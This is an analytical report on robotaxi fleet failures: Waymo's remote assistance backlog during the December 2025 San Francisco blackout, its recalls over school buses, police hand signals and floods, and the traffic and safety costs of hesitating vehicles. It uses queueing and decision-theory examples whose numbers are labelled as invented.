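When a system cannot continue the trip, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. California's regulation, quoted in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), defines this as "a low-risk operating condition" that a vehicle resorts to when its automated driving system fails or when a human driver does not respond properly to a request to take over. The definition does not specify where the vehicle may stop or how low the risk must be.

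According to the letter, Waymo's cars choose where to stop in an emergency the same way they choose where to drop off a rider. The software weighs safety, parking laws, the rider's experience and the effect on congestion, using a detailed map and live information such as whether the kerb is free. In dense traffic, there may be no free kerb nearby. Pulling over can also mean driving through a scene the system has misinterpreted, as in the Cruise collision, when the taxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

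The inside of an intersection is a poor place for a minimal risk condition. A car waiting at the stop line blocks one lane, but a car stopped in the middle can block traffic from every direction, and another vehicle may hit it side-on. Its passengers also have to cross live lanes to reach the pavement. A car should therefore ask for help before it enters the intersection. This conflicts with creeping forward for a better view, since a car that becomes uncertain after creeping out will have to wait inside the intersection.

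In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of automation. In his view, a system belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help. If it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at Level 3, where a system may count on a human to take over. A remote assistant does not take over the driving, but that difference matters little to drivers stuck behind a car that will not move until a human answers.

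### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote driving, a human steers and brakes the vehicle over a video link, whereas in remote assistance the human only advises or confirms and the vehicle drives itself.

If a remote driver's video arrives half a second late, a car at city speed has already moved several metres. Remote assistance tolerates network delay better because nobody is steering the car from a distance. But if the car stands still until it gets an answer, every delay makes the stop longer.

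Waymo's remote assistance staff can look through the car's cameras, help it route around an obstruction or turn round, and play messages to people nearby through external speakers. They can also tell the car that a lane is closed or ask it to use a particular lane. In the most complex cases, they can propose a path "for the vehicle to consider", as Waymo put it in a quote published by Gizmodo. The car decides whether to follow that path, though Gizmodo notes that some people might still call this remote driving.

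Leaving that decision to the car means it may also get stuck by rejecting all of the assistant's suggestions. Smith says this possibility deserves more attention. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told city supervisors that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Firefighters then have to get in and drive it away. SFMTA's *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) warns that firefighters will not be able to do this with future vehicles that have no steering wheel or pedals, which would have to be towed.

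### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. The timeline below combines PG&E's figures, as reported by Smart Cities Dive (2025), with two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services. One is from Waymo (2026), and the other is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written on behalf of several city departments.

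| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | First dark signals detected | Waymo |
| 1:09 p.m. | PG&E's "significant outage" begins | Smart Cities Dive |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaks at about 130,000 customers | Smart Cities Dive |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline | SFMTA |
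| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal | Waymo |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with self-driving cars | SFMTA |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where power is still out | Waymo |

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop. The car sometimes also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the reply. The company introduced these checks out of caution early in its service, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and they had worked in smaller outages. On December 20, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars stood at intersections and added to the congestion.

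#### How many cars stopped

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused to disclose the number of stalled cars at a CPUC conference on January 9, 2026, citing trade secrets. Three weeks after the conference, Waymo released some figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the outage area. In 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, the cars met the CPUC's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

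The 1,593 stops averaged about 1.9 per vehicle. Some accounts, including the hearing summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), mistakenly reported them as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo told KQED that staff or tow trucks had to retrieve a car 62 times.

Waymo points out that the count includes stops for ordinary congestion and for other drivers' erratic behaviour. If all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made one long stop for about every four successful crossings, a poor record in a situation they are supposed to handle. The true rate is lower, but the filing does not break the stops down by cause or duration. Waymo also argues that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. Some cars may therefore have been waiting for approval of a move they would have made correctly without it.

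#### What the city added

San Francisco's agencies describe a longer disruption than Waymo does. They identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of these incidents involved more than one self-driving car. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. First responders recorded moving at least four cars themselves, whereas Waymo knew of two.

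The agencies caution that staff were too busy to record everything and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. Still, the backlog of confirmation requests does not explain every stalled car that day. Waymo reported in its filing that it had no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours and that requests surged at about 5 p.m. But dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m., and firefighters had to move a Waymo car near the burning substation soon after 2:20 p.m.

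The hotline had already failed on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

#### Whether the mobile network failed

The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Several experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with remote staff. Smith listed this as a possible cause, along with the cars rejecting the advice they received or Waymo managing its queue of requests badly, but labelled all three speculation.

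Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, and neither its public statement nor its filing mentions a loss of network service. Most of the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, which would be hard to explain if the whole fleet had lost its connection for hours. A weak or intermittent connection could still have made the waits longer, but without connection records, an outsider cannot tell a slow reply from one that took several attempts to arrive.

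#### Software or management

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, which The Voice of San Francisco covered, Waymo said it delayed because PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic and because Waymo's own protocol was to let riders finish their trips.

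Koopman's distinction is useful, but the two causes are hard to separate because Waymo's software made the cars wait for confirmation, and its managers had to make sure that staff could keep up with the requests. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal vehicle-safety regulator, rejected the idea that the event was too unusual to plan for. "California loses power all the time," she told Axios.

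The blackout offers no useful comparison with other operators. Elon Musk said Tesla's robotaxis were unaffected, but those in San Francisco had human drivers on board. It is unclear whether Amazon's Zoox, which runs a small driverless service, had any trouble.

### How a backlog grows

Waymo has not released its request rate or answering speed for that evening, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the fleet's vehicles meet 200 dark signals a minute, and staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 5% of encounters prompt a request, 10 requests arrive each minute and no lasting backlog forms. If 15% do, 30 arrive and the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After 30 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 15 minutes for an answer.

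The tipping point is 10%, so a modest rise in how often cars request help can turn a system with spare capacity into one with a steadily growing backlog. Cars might request help more often after dark, or when other drivers behave less predictably.

In practice the backlog grows more slowly, because a stopped car does not reach any more dark signals and so sends fewer new requests. Suppose there are 800 cars in the area and q of them are waiting. The backlog then changes each minute by:

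30 × (1 − q / 800) − 20

After 30 minutes, about 180 cars are waiting instead of 300, and a new request takes 9 minutes. The queue stops growing at about 267 cars, because the remaining cars send only 20 requests a minute. A third of the fleet then remains stopped, with a wait of about 13 minutes. The formula does not include the requests that may come from cars blocked by stationary ones, which would lengthen the queue.

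A backlog also continues after new requests slow down. If 300 requests are waiting and new ones fall to 10 a minute, staff need another 30 minutes to catch up. Suspending the ride service does not free the cars already waiting, and cars returning to the depot still have to cross dark signals. This may partly explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo suspended service.

#### Why ordinary days give no warning

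With the same invented numbers, the staff would seem more than sufficient on a normal day. If requests arrive independently at an average of 10 a minute, more than 20 arrive in only about 0.2% of minutes, and staff clear the excess almost at once. Requests rarely bunch together because one car's difficulty is unrelated to another's.

During a blackout, requests for help are no longer independent, because hundreds of cars encounter dark signals at once. Each request is sensible, since a car that is unsure about a dark signal should check before it crosses. But the same few people have to answer all the requests, so the precaution fails when many cars take it together. A test with one car would not reveal the problem, because that car would get its answer promptly.

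Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide in March 2026, KQED reported. They work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Each assistant covers about 43 vehicles, or more if the 70 work in shifts. At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the city could rely on people in the Philippines in an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, replied that the assistants' location had not contributed to the delays and that the company can increase staffing as demand rises. The queue calculation supports Jain's point about location, because a backlog depends on how many requests staff can answer, not where they work. However, Waymo's representatives could not say how many extra staff they had hired for surges.

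Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reported that Cummings and Koopman want to require operators to get additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. Cummings also wants federal rules that require backup remote operations. San Francisco's agencies asked for emergency plans that scale with the fleet, and for joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's current rulemaking needed to address. The case for rules based on fleet size is strong, because a fleet of ten cars cannot have a backlog like this one, and a large fleet's records may show no sign of the problem before it happens.

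### Changing the rule for dark signals

After the blackout, Waymo introduced an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as without power and notify its cars. Jain said that cars that meet dark signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

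Bayes' rule explains why regional information helps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one signal in 1,000 is dark on an ordinary day, and that the car fails to see a working light on 1% of approaches because of glare or a truck in the way. When the car sees no light, the probability that the signal is really dark is:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

In most such cases the signal is working, so the car has good reason to check. If 90% of the signals in a marked region are dark, the probability that the signal is really dark rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01), or about 99.9%. The car then has much less reason to ask for help, even though its camera is no more accurate.

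In the queue example, if 1% of encounters prompted a request instead of 15%, staff would receive 2 requests a minute and clear a backlog of 300 in about 17 minutes.

The regional message may not reach the cars if the mobile network fails first. If the marked region is out of date, a car may treat a working signal as an all-way stop and pull out in front of drivers who have a green light. The message also covers only the state of the signals. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where a car that has received the message still has to interpret the officer's hand signals.

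### Treating each vehicle as independent

Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others in pictures from the blackout. He argues that this kind of gridlock may be hard to clear if the operator treats each vehicle as independent rather than as part of a larger system. Staff may have to free particular cars before the others can move.

Suppose ten cars are lined up at a dark signal and all ask for help. If staff take requests in order of arrival and the first car's request arrives last, they will first answer nine cars that are blocked and cannot act on the answers. If they answer the first car first, the whole line can start to move. To find that car, the system has to identify which vehicles are blocking which, and requests from individual cars may not include that information. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) quotes Sam Gebler, president of the local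 firefighters' union, as saying that when the first car in such a line does not know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights".

Waymo said at the March hearing that it had created a form of triage for operational problems, according to SFCTA. This could address part of Smith's concern if the triage accounts for which cars are blocking others, but SFCTA's summary does not include that detail. Closer coordination also makes a fleet more dependent on a shared service, so more cars stop when that service fails.

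### Fleet-wide stoppages without an unfamiliar scene

On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan, China. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the stoppages began at 8:57 p.m. and that there were minor collisions. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. The doors could be opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic.

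Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The cause was still under investigation at the time. "System failure" could mean faulty software, a lost connection or a failed central server. A misread scene is an unlikely cause, because so many cars in different places stopped on the same evening.

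In San Francisco the cars could still drive, and most did so once their request for help was answered or the way was clear. A better model of dark signals would have reduced the number of stops there, but it would not have helped in Wuhan. Preventing a repeat of the Wuhan failure requires backup systems and better decisions about where a car stops when it loses a service it depends on. An elevated road is about as bad a place to stop in a minimal risk condition as the middle of an intersection.

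### The gridlock of July 4, 2026

San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks drew more people than expected, many of them in cars. Afterwards, dozens of Waymo vehicles got stuck in traffic in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

Waymo said extreme congestion had disrupted its operations and drained some of its cars' batteries (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). An electric car that stands in traffic for hours still has to power its computers, sensors and air conditioning. Each car that ran out of power then became an obstacle itself.

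Battery failure does not explain all of the problems. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that Waymo's cars were already struggling with growing crowds and traffic before the fireworks began, and that self-driving cars later got stuck in travel lanes. Gazetteer SF reported that cars that still had power also made errors. These descriptions fit the difficulties planners have with crowds and dense traffic, but no public data show what the cars detected or why they stopped. Some may have been blocked by traffic, as the human drivers around them were.

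*Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes a letter in which Uber also blamed Waymo's cars for several key obstructions. Uber competes with Waymo for passengers, and Barmann lists the large number of cars among the other causes of the traffic.

According to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, at least two Waymo cars elsewhere in the city made the opposite error that same night. They drove over lit fireworks, and one car caught fire.

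San Francisco restricted self-driving cars in advance for Fleet Week in October 2026, another event that draws large crowds. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reported that officials cited "lessons learned" from July 4. Keeping cars away from a crowd works whether the main problem is perception, planning or batteries, but it doesn't help in a blackout, which comes without warning when cars are already on the road.

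## When a vehicle yields correctly and then moves too soon

Complaints about stalled robotaxis give operators a reason to make their cars less hesitant. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reported that Waymo had been trying to make its cars more "confidently assertive". One San Francisco resident had mixed feelings. She did not want to sit behind a Waymo that stopped fully in a quiet neighbourhood with nobody around, but a friend had told her about one that slowed at an intersection without stopping.

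Waymo has also had to recall its software because its cars yielded to a school bus or a police officer and then moved too soon.

### The school-bus recall

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side, is out. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped or begun to stop for such a bus and then driven on too early.

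In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes how this defect occurred. The car first yields correctly to the bus. While yielding, it predicts what the bus and other road users intend to do, and determines that it may be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Features that Waymo added to keep its cars from holding up public buses, school buses and similar vehicles then make the car move off, past the flashing lights.

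The features were already in the software, but this behaviour appeared only with a release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. The filing does not explain why the new method failed around school buses. Perhaps the system predicted that a bus standing in the road with its engine running was about to leave.

Each part could have worked properly by itself. Letting a bus pull out is good driving, and the new prediction method may have been more accurate on average. The error arose because one part acted on the other's output, so a test of prediction accuracy alone could easily have missed it. A monitor for unfamiliar scenes would probably have missed it too, since stopped school buses are common. The cars had also begun to yield, which suggests they had detected the bus correctly.

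| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| September 22 | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds before the stop arm is back in |
| September 25 | First of 12 citations |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
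| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| November 5–17 | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| November 14 | Last of the 12 citations |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo submits the recall report |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

Waymo decided on the fix 38 days after the first known event and finished installing it on every car 18 days later, before it filed the recall.

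### Citations, incidents and collisions

Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour. The count does not measure how often it happened, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it. Waymo found the September 22 event through its own monitoring, and that event brought no citation.

The school district in Austin, Texas, kept a separate count of 19 incidents in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The district counted these incidents regardless of why the car passed the bus. Waymo's 12 citations may include some of the same incidents, so adding the two numbers could count those twice.

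Five of the Austin incidents happened after November 5, when Waymo assured the district in a letter that software updates were in place. Because the rollout lasted until November 17, some of those cars may still have had the old software. In that case the assurance was premature, but the incidents would not show that the fix had failed. In one of the five, a student crossed in front of a car, and moments later the car drove past a bus while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school.

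NHTSA's investigation covers more than the defect in the recall. The agency opened it after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), describes the incident that prompted it. A car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near students getting off, turned left around it and drove past the stop arm. NHTSA wrote that the car failed "to stop and remain stopped", which could describe either a car that yielded and then moved or one that never stopped.

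The letter asks Waymo how many times each of its vehicles has encountered a stopped school bus, a figure needed to convert the incident counts into a rate. It also requests video showing the car's planned path beside its predictions for other road users, which could reveal whether a wrong prediction preceded each incident. Finally, it asks whether the car or a remote assistant decides that the car may pass a stopped bus, and by what criteria.

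BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, describing the recall as "related to appropriately slowing and stopping in these scenarios". The filing describes a narrower defect, in which cars slowed or stopped and then started again too soon.

Waymo says no collision resulted from this behaviour. It accepts that driving past a stopped bus may be riskier than staying put, but says the sensors and software that detect and avoid people kept working throughout. NHTSA is concerned that such driving may increase the risk of crashes and injuries, and notes that pedestrians were nearby in the incident it described.

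The absence of collisions is weak evidence by itself. If each of the 12 cited events had carried a 20% risk of a collision, the chance of having none would have been about 7%. Nobody suggests the risk was that high, but 12 events are too few to show that it was low. Waymo's point about the sensors is stronger, because a car that detects a child early enough can brake. The point is weakest for a child who steps out from behind the bus, because the sensors cannot detect the child until the last moment, and this danger is partly why drivers have to wait for the stop arm.

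### Whether the fix worked

The update changed the car's priorities so that it should stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, even if its software determines that it is in someone's way. Waymo made other improvements to how its cars behave around school buses.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall has fixed the problem. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reports that NHTSA said most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had updated every car.

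The incidents clearly continued after the update. Most occurred after it, but they did not necessarily become more frequent, because that period was much longer. The defective release was in broad use for about nine school weeks, and roughly 36 more passed between the end of the rollout and the start of the query. At a constant weekly rate, about 80% of the incidents would fall in the later period. If the actual share was just over half, and all the earlier incidents came from those nine weeks, the weekly rate fell by about three quarters.

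The later incidents may also have a different cause. A car that fails to recognize a school bus, or recognizes it too late to stop, would break the same law without its software having determined that the car was in the way. In that case, the fix could have worked as Waymo described and still left a serious problem. NHTSA needs both the number of encounters and the cause of each violation to tell whether the fix failed or was incomplete.

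### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, 2026, according to a company statement in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other intersections where people direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole driverless fleet, and reported that the cars had "failed to stay stopped for police hand signals".

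The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, and the collision happened after something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, so this fix also came before the recall.

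At least three internal causes could explain this sequence. The tracker may have dropped the officer once the detections stopped, and the system may have lost the instruction along with the officer's track. The system may instead have kept the track but treated the missing hand signal as permission to go. Or it may have kept the instruction but then misread something else, such as another person's gesture or the movement of nearby traffic, as a new instruction.

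The published accounts do not show which of these causes was responsible. Each would need a different repair. For example, keeping hidden people in memory for longer would help with the first cause but not the other two. According to Claims Journal, the update is meant to make the cars respond better to manual commands from police and other emergency staff, which is compatible with all three causes.

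#### How long an instruction lasts

A driver who has seen an officer's raised hand knows that the order still applies while a passing truck blocks the officer from view. A driving system needs an explicit or learned way to keep following the order and to estimate how long it lasts.

Suppose an officer changes the instruction at random moments, once every 30 seconds on average. The chance that the last instruction still stands t seconds after the car loses sight of the officer is:

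P(unchanged after t seconds) = e^(−t/30)

After 3 seconds, about as long as a passing truck might block the view, the chance is 90%. A car that went back to obeying a green light at that point would be wrong nine times out of ten. But a car that waited until the chance fell below 1% would stand still for 138 seconds, which would look like ordinary hesitation to the drivers behind it.

The self-driving car can use other evidence to shorten the wait. If other cars from the same direction start to move through the junction, the officer has probably waved them on. The self-driving car can also edge sideways or forward to get the officer back in view, if doing so does not break the order to stop.

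Hogan raises harder cases in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*. The person who waves a car through a red light may not be a police officer, or an officer may direct a robotaxi onto a road where it is not allowed to drive. Hogan argues that driving is social behaviour as well as a set of rules, and expects companies to solve such cases "recall by recall". That is plausible for errors that recur often enough to notice, but less reassuring for rare ones, because the first sign of this error may have been a collision.

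#### The 2024 assessment

In 2024, the German testing company TÜV SÜD assessed how Waymo's robotaxis deal with first responders. techyes' *Waymo robotaxi first responder tuv sud analysis* (2024) compared the assessment with several incidents. In October 2024, a Waymo in Austin ignored police directing traffic outside a football game. Another one nearby partly blocked an intersection and kept an escorted bus from passing. Waymo called these incidents minor.

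The Austin car did not obey the police, while the car in the 2026 recall obeyed an officer at first and then stopped obeying. An examiner who stands in clear view and gives a single hand signal could catch the first error but not the second. To catch both, the examiner must move out of sight behind a vehicle while the order is still in force, and the test must run long enough to show whether the car remains stopped.

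An assessment also applies only to the software version tested. The school-bus defect appeared when an update changed how a long-standing feature behaved, and an update could cause a similar defect in how a car responds to hand signals. A good result from 2024 would therefore be weak evidence about the software of November 2026 unless somebody repeated the test after each relevant update.

### Slowing for a flood without stopping

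A car can also slow down for a hazard when it needs to stop. On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the city, according to Transport Topics.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that, on faster roads, "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable. Entering the water can make a vehicle lose control.

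Slowing down is often sensible when the system is unsure, because it leaves more time to observe and shortens the distance the car needs to stop. These benefits are lost if the car never then decides to stop. Depth matters more than speed in a flood, so entering slowly removes only part of the danger. The car should have driven normally if the water was a shallow puddle and stopped short of it if it was deep, but it slowed down and drove in.

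While it worked on a lasting fix, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where floods are more likely. This avoids the need to judge water depth, but it also removes service on days when the roads turn out to be dry.

### Two errors with unequal costs

A planner can treat staying and moving as a bet. Let p be the car's estimate of the probability that it should stay put. If it moves when it should have stayed, the cost is C_move. If it waits when it could have gone, the cost is C_wait. The expected costs are:

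moving: p × C_move

waiting: (1 − p) × C_wait

Moving is the better choice only when its expected cost is lower, which means when p is below a threshold p*:

p* = C_wait / (C_wait + C_move)

The threshold falls as the harm from a wrong move increases and rises as the harm from a needless wait increases. The table applies the formula to a dark traffic signal and a stopped school bus, using invented penalties. A needless wait has a penalty of 1 at the bus and 2 at the signal, because waiting at the signal holds up traffic from several directions. The penalty for a wrong move is about a hundred times higher at the bus, because driving past it may kill a child, whereas drivers at a dark signal are moving slowly and looking out for one another. In both cases the car estimates a 1% chance that it should stay put.

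| | Dark signal | School bus |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless wait | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of a wrong move | 98 | 9,999 |
| Threshold p* | 2% | 0.01% |
| Expected cost of moving at p = 1% | 0.98 | 99.99 |
| Expected cost of waiting at p = 1% | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| Better choice | Move | Wait |

The car should go at the dark signal and wait at the bus, even though its estimate is 1% in both cases. No single threshold produces both choices. If the threshold is above 1%, the car drives past the bus, where going has about a hundred times the expected harm of waiting. If it is below 1%, the car waits at the signal, where waiting has twice the expected harm of going. One needless wait does little harm, but during a power cut hundreds of cars may do the same at once.

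A company that responds to complaints about stalled cars by raising one general threshold will therefore also make its cars bolder around school buses. Nothing in the recall filing suggests that Waymo did this. The filing attributes the problem to a change in prediction and does not mention the effort to make the cars more assertive. In the formula, a car that wrongly concludes it is blocking a bus overestimates C_wait. At p = 1%, C_wait would have to rise from 1 to more than 101 before the car moved.

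When the stop arm is plainly out, however, p is close to 100%, and no reasonable penalty for delay would justify moving. The old software may have given the obstruction features priority regardless of p. Or it may have treated the prediction that the bus was about to leave as evidence that the stop was over, which would have lowered p. Waymo's fix replaces this trade-off with a fixed order of priorities, in which staying stopped for the bus comes first.

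A fixed rule is also quicker to test when the threshold is very low. To act on a threshold of 0.01%, the car needs probability estimates that are reliable to about one in 10,000. Engineers would need about 30,000 encounters without an error to show with 95% confidence that the car wrongly drives on in fewer than one in 10,000. They can check much sooner whether the car recognizes flashing lights and an extended arm, although it still has to recognize them every time.

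Waiting can also be dangerous. In January 2026, a Waymo in Los Angeles was approaching a green light when it began to slow for a uniformed officer who stood partly in the road, directing traffic. The Waymo and an SUV then collided, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which gives the Waymo's speed as 0 mph and lists no reported injuries. Slowing for the officer may well have been correct, but C_wait has to include both the lost time and the chance that a driver behind expects the car to continue.

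The strict rule for school buses can also leave a car stuck. If a bus breaks down with its stop arm out, or its driver forgets to switch off the lights, the car will wait until somebody intervenes. Letting the car pass after a set time would bring back the original error, so it would have to ask a remote assistant, as Waymo's cars sometimes do when traffic lights are out.

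## What a hesitating vehicle does to the traffic around it

A short hesitation at a busy junction can delay other drivers by several minutes in total. Suppose a lane gets 30 seconds of green in every 90-second cycle, and 13 cars arrive per cycle. One car can get through every two seconds, so the lane has room for 15 per cycle. If a self-driving car at the front waits 10 seconds, only 10 cars get through and three must wait for the next green. With 13 new arrivals, 16 cars then need that green, and one misses it. Four cars have each waited an extra cycle, which adds up to six minutes. If only nine cars arrived per cycle, all of them would still get through despite the hesitation.

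### The argument that hesitation is also dangerous

Delay is a nuisance, but stopping is usually the safest thing a confused driver can do. Confident-looking hesitation, where a misunderstanding passes for caution, may be an exception. The argument has four premises:

- Other people take a stop as a decision to yield, and act on it.
- The vehicle may then move, because it never decided to yield.
- Passengers and remote staff get no warning that the system has misunderstood the scene.
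- Companies and regulators easily count a stop without a crash as a success, so nobody repairs the cause.

If all four hold, a car that looks cautious can draw people into its path while nobody is in a position to intervene.

### How people respond to a stop

When a driverless car stops at a crossing, pedestrians cannot make eye contact with a driver and must judge what the car will do almost entirely from its movement. Drivers behind the car also have to guess what it will do next, and crash reports include cases where they guessed wrong.

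In December 2025, a Waymo queueing at a red light in Austin moved forward a short distance when the light turned green, then stopped again because it had detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby. The pickup truck behind it kept going and hit it, according to the federal report that Platform Aeronaut reproduces. In Phoenix a month later, a Waymo moved off on green and stopped to let oncoming traffic pass before an unprotected left turn. The car that had been waiting behind it rear-ended it.

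Both drivers may have taken the Waymo's first movement as a sign that it would continue. In the argument, people make the opposite mistake and expect the car to stay put. The two crashes fit the idea that people act on what a car seems about to do, but the reports do not record what either driver was thinking or whether they were looking at the road.

Crash reports are generally a poor source for such details. Alam and Zhang used a language model to extract information from 970 California collision reports dated October 2014 to March 2026. On average, the reports scored 0.97 for the broad context of a crash but only 0.48 for the finer details of how road users interacted. They are not detailed enough to establish how often someone mistook a stop for a signal to go ahead.

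A stopped self-driving car can also block emergency crews. In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department described fire engines that ended up nose to nose with a Waymo. The car had detected the siren and stopped, but the crew needed it to get out of the way.

Observers can also disagree about what a slow movement means. In March 2026, a man in Austin filmed a Waymo inching forward in front of an ambulance without getting out of its way. Waymo told CBS News that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to make room.

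The best-supported premise, based on Waymo's recalls over school buses and police hand signals, is that a stopped car may move too soon. In Austin, a Waymo passed a bus while a student was still in the road, but the student could have relied on the bus's flashing lights, so the case does not show that the car's own stop encouraged anyone to cross. A car that starts moving can also still brake for a person it detects. A misleading stop could plausibly draw someone into the road, where the car then hits them, but none of these cases establishes that full sequence.

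### Whether anyone gets a warning

Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice, which counts against the third premise whenever the system detects that it is having difficulty. Remote advice does not help when learned inertia or a confident but wrong prediction causes the stop, because the system then detects no uncertainty.

Companies could also alert staff when a car has stood still for too long. However, Markey (2026), a US senator who had investigated remote assistance at several companies, told NHTSA that their policies, standards and staff qualifications "vary widely".

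In some cases, people outside the company reported the problem. When a Waymo stopped on light-rail tracks in Phoenix, a transit employee noticed it and notified the agency's operations staff, according to GDN Online. The passenger saw the train and got out. The car may have already requested help and been waiting for an answer.

The premise is therefore too strong as a general claim. It is most convincing for short stops, where the car moves again before a remote assistant could look at the scene.

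### Rear-end collisions

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,437 crashes of light self-driving vehicles that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. Of these, 446 were rear-end crashes, and in 97% of them the other vehicle hit the self-driving one. Driverless vehicles hit from behind were stopped in 78% of cases, moving at a lower steady speed in 13% and slowing down in 9%. For vehicles with a safety driver, the shares were 68%, 15% and 17%.

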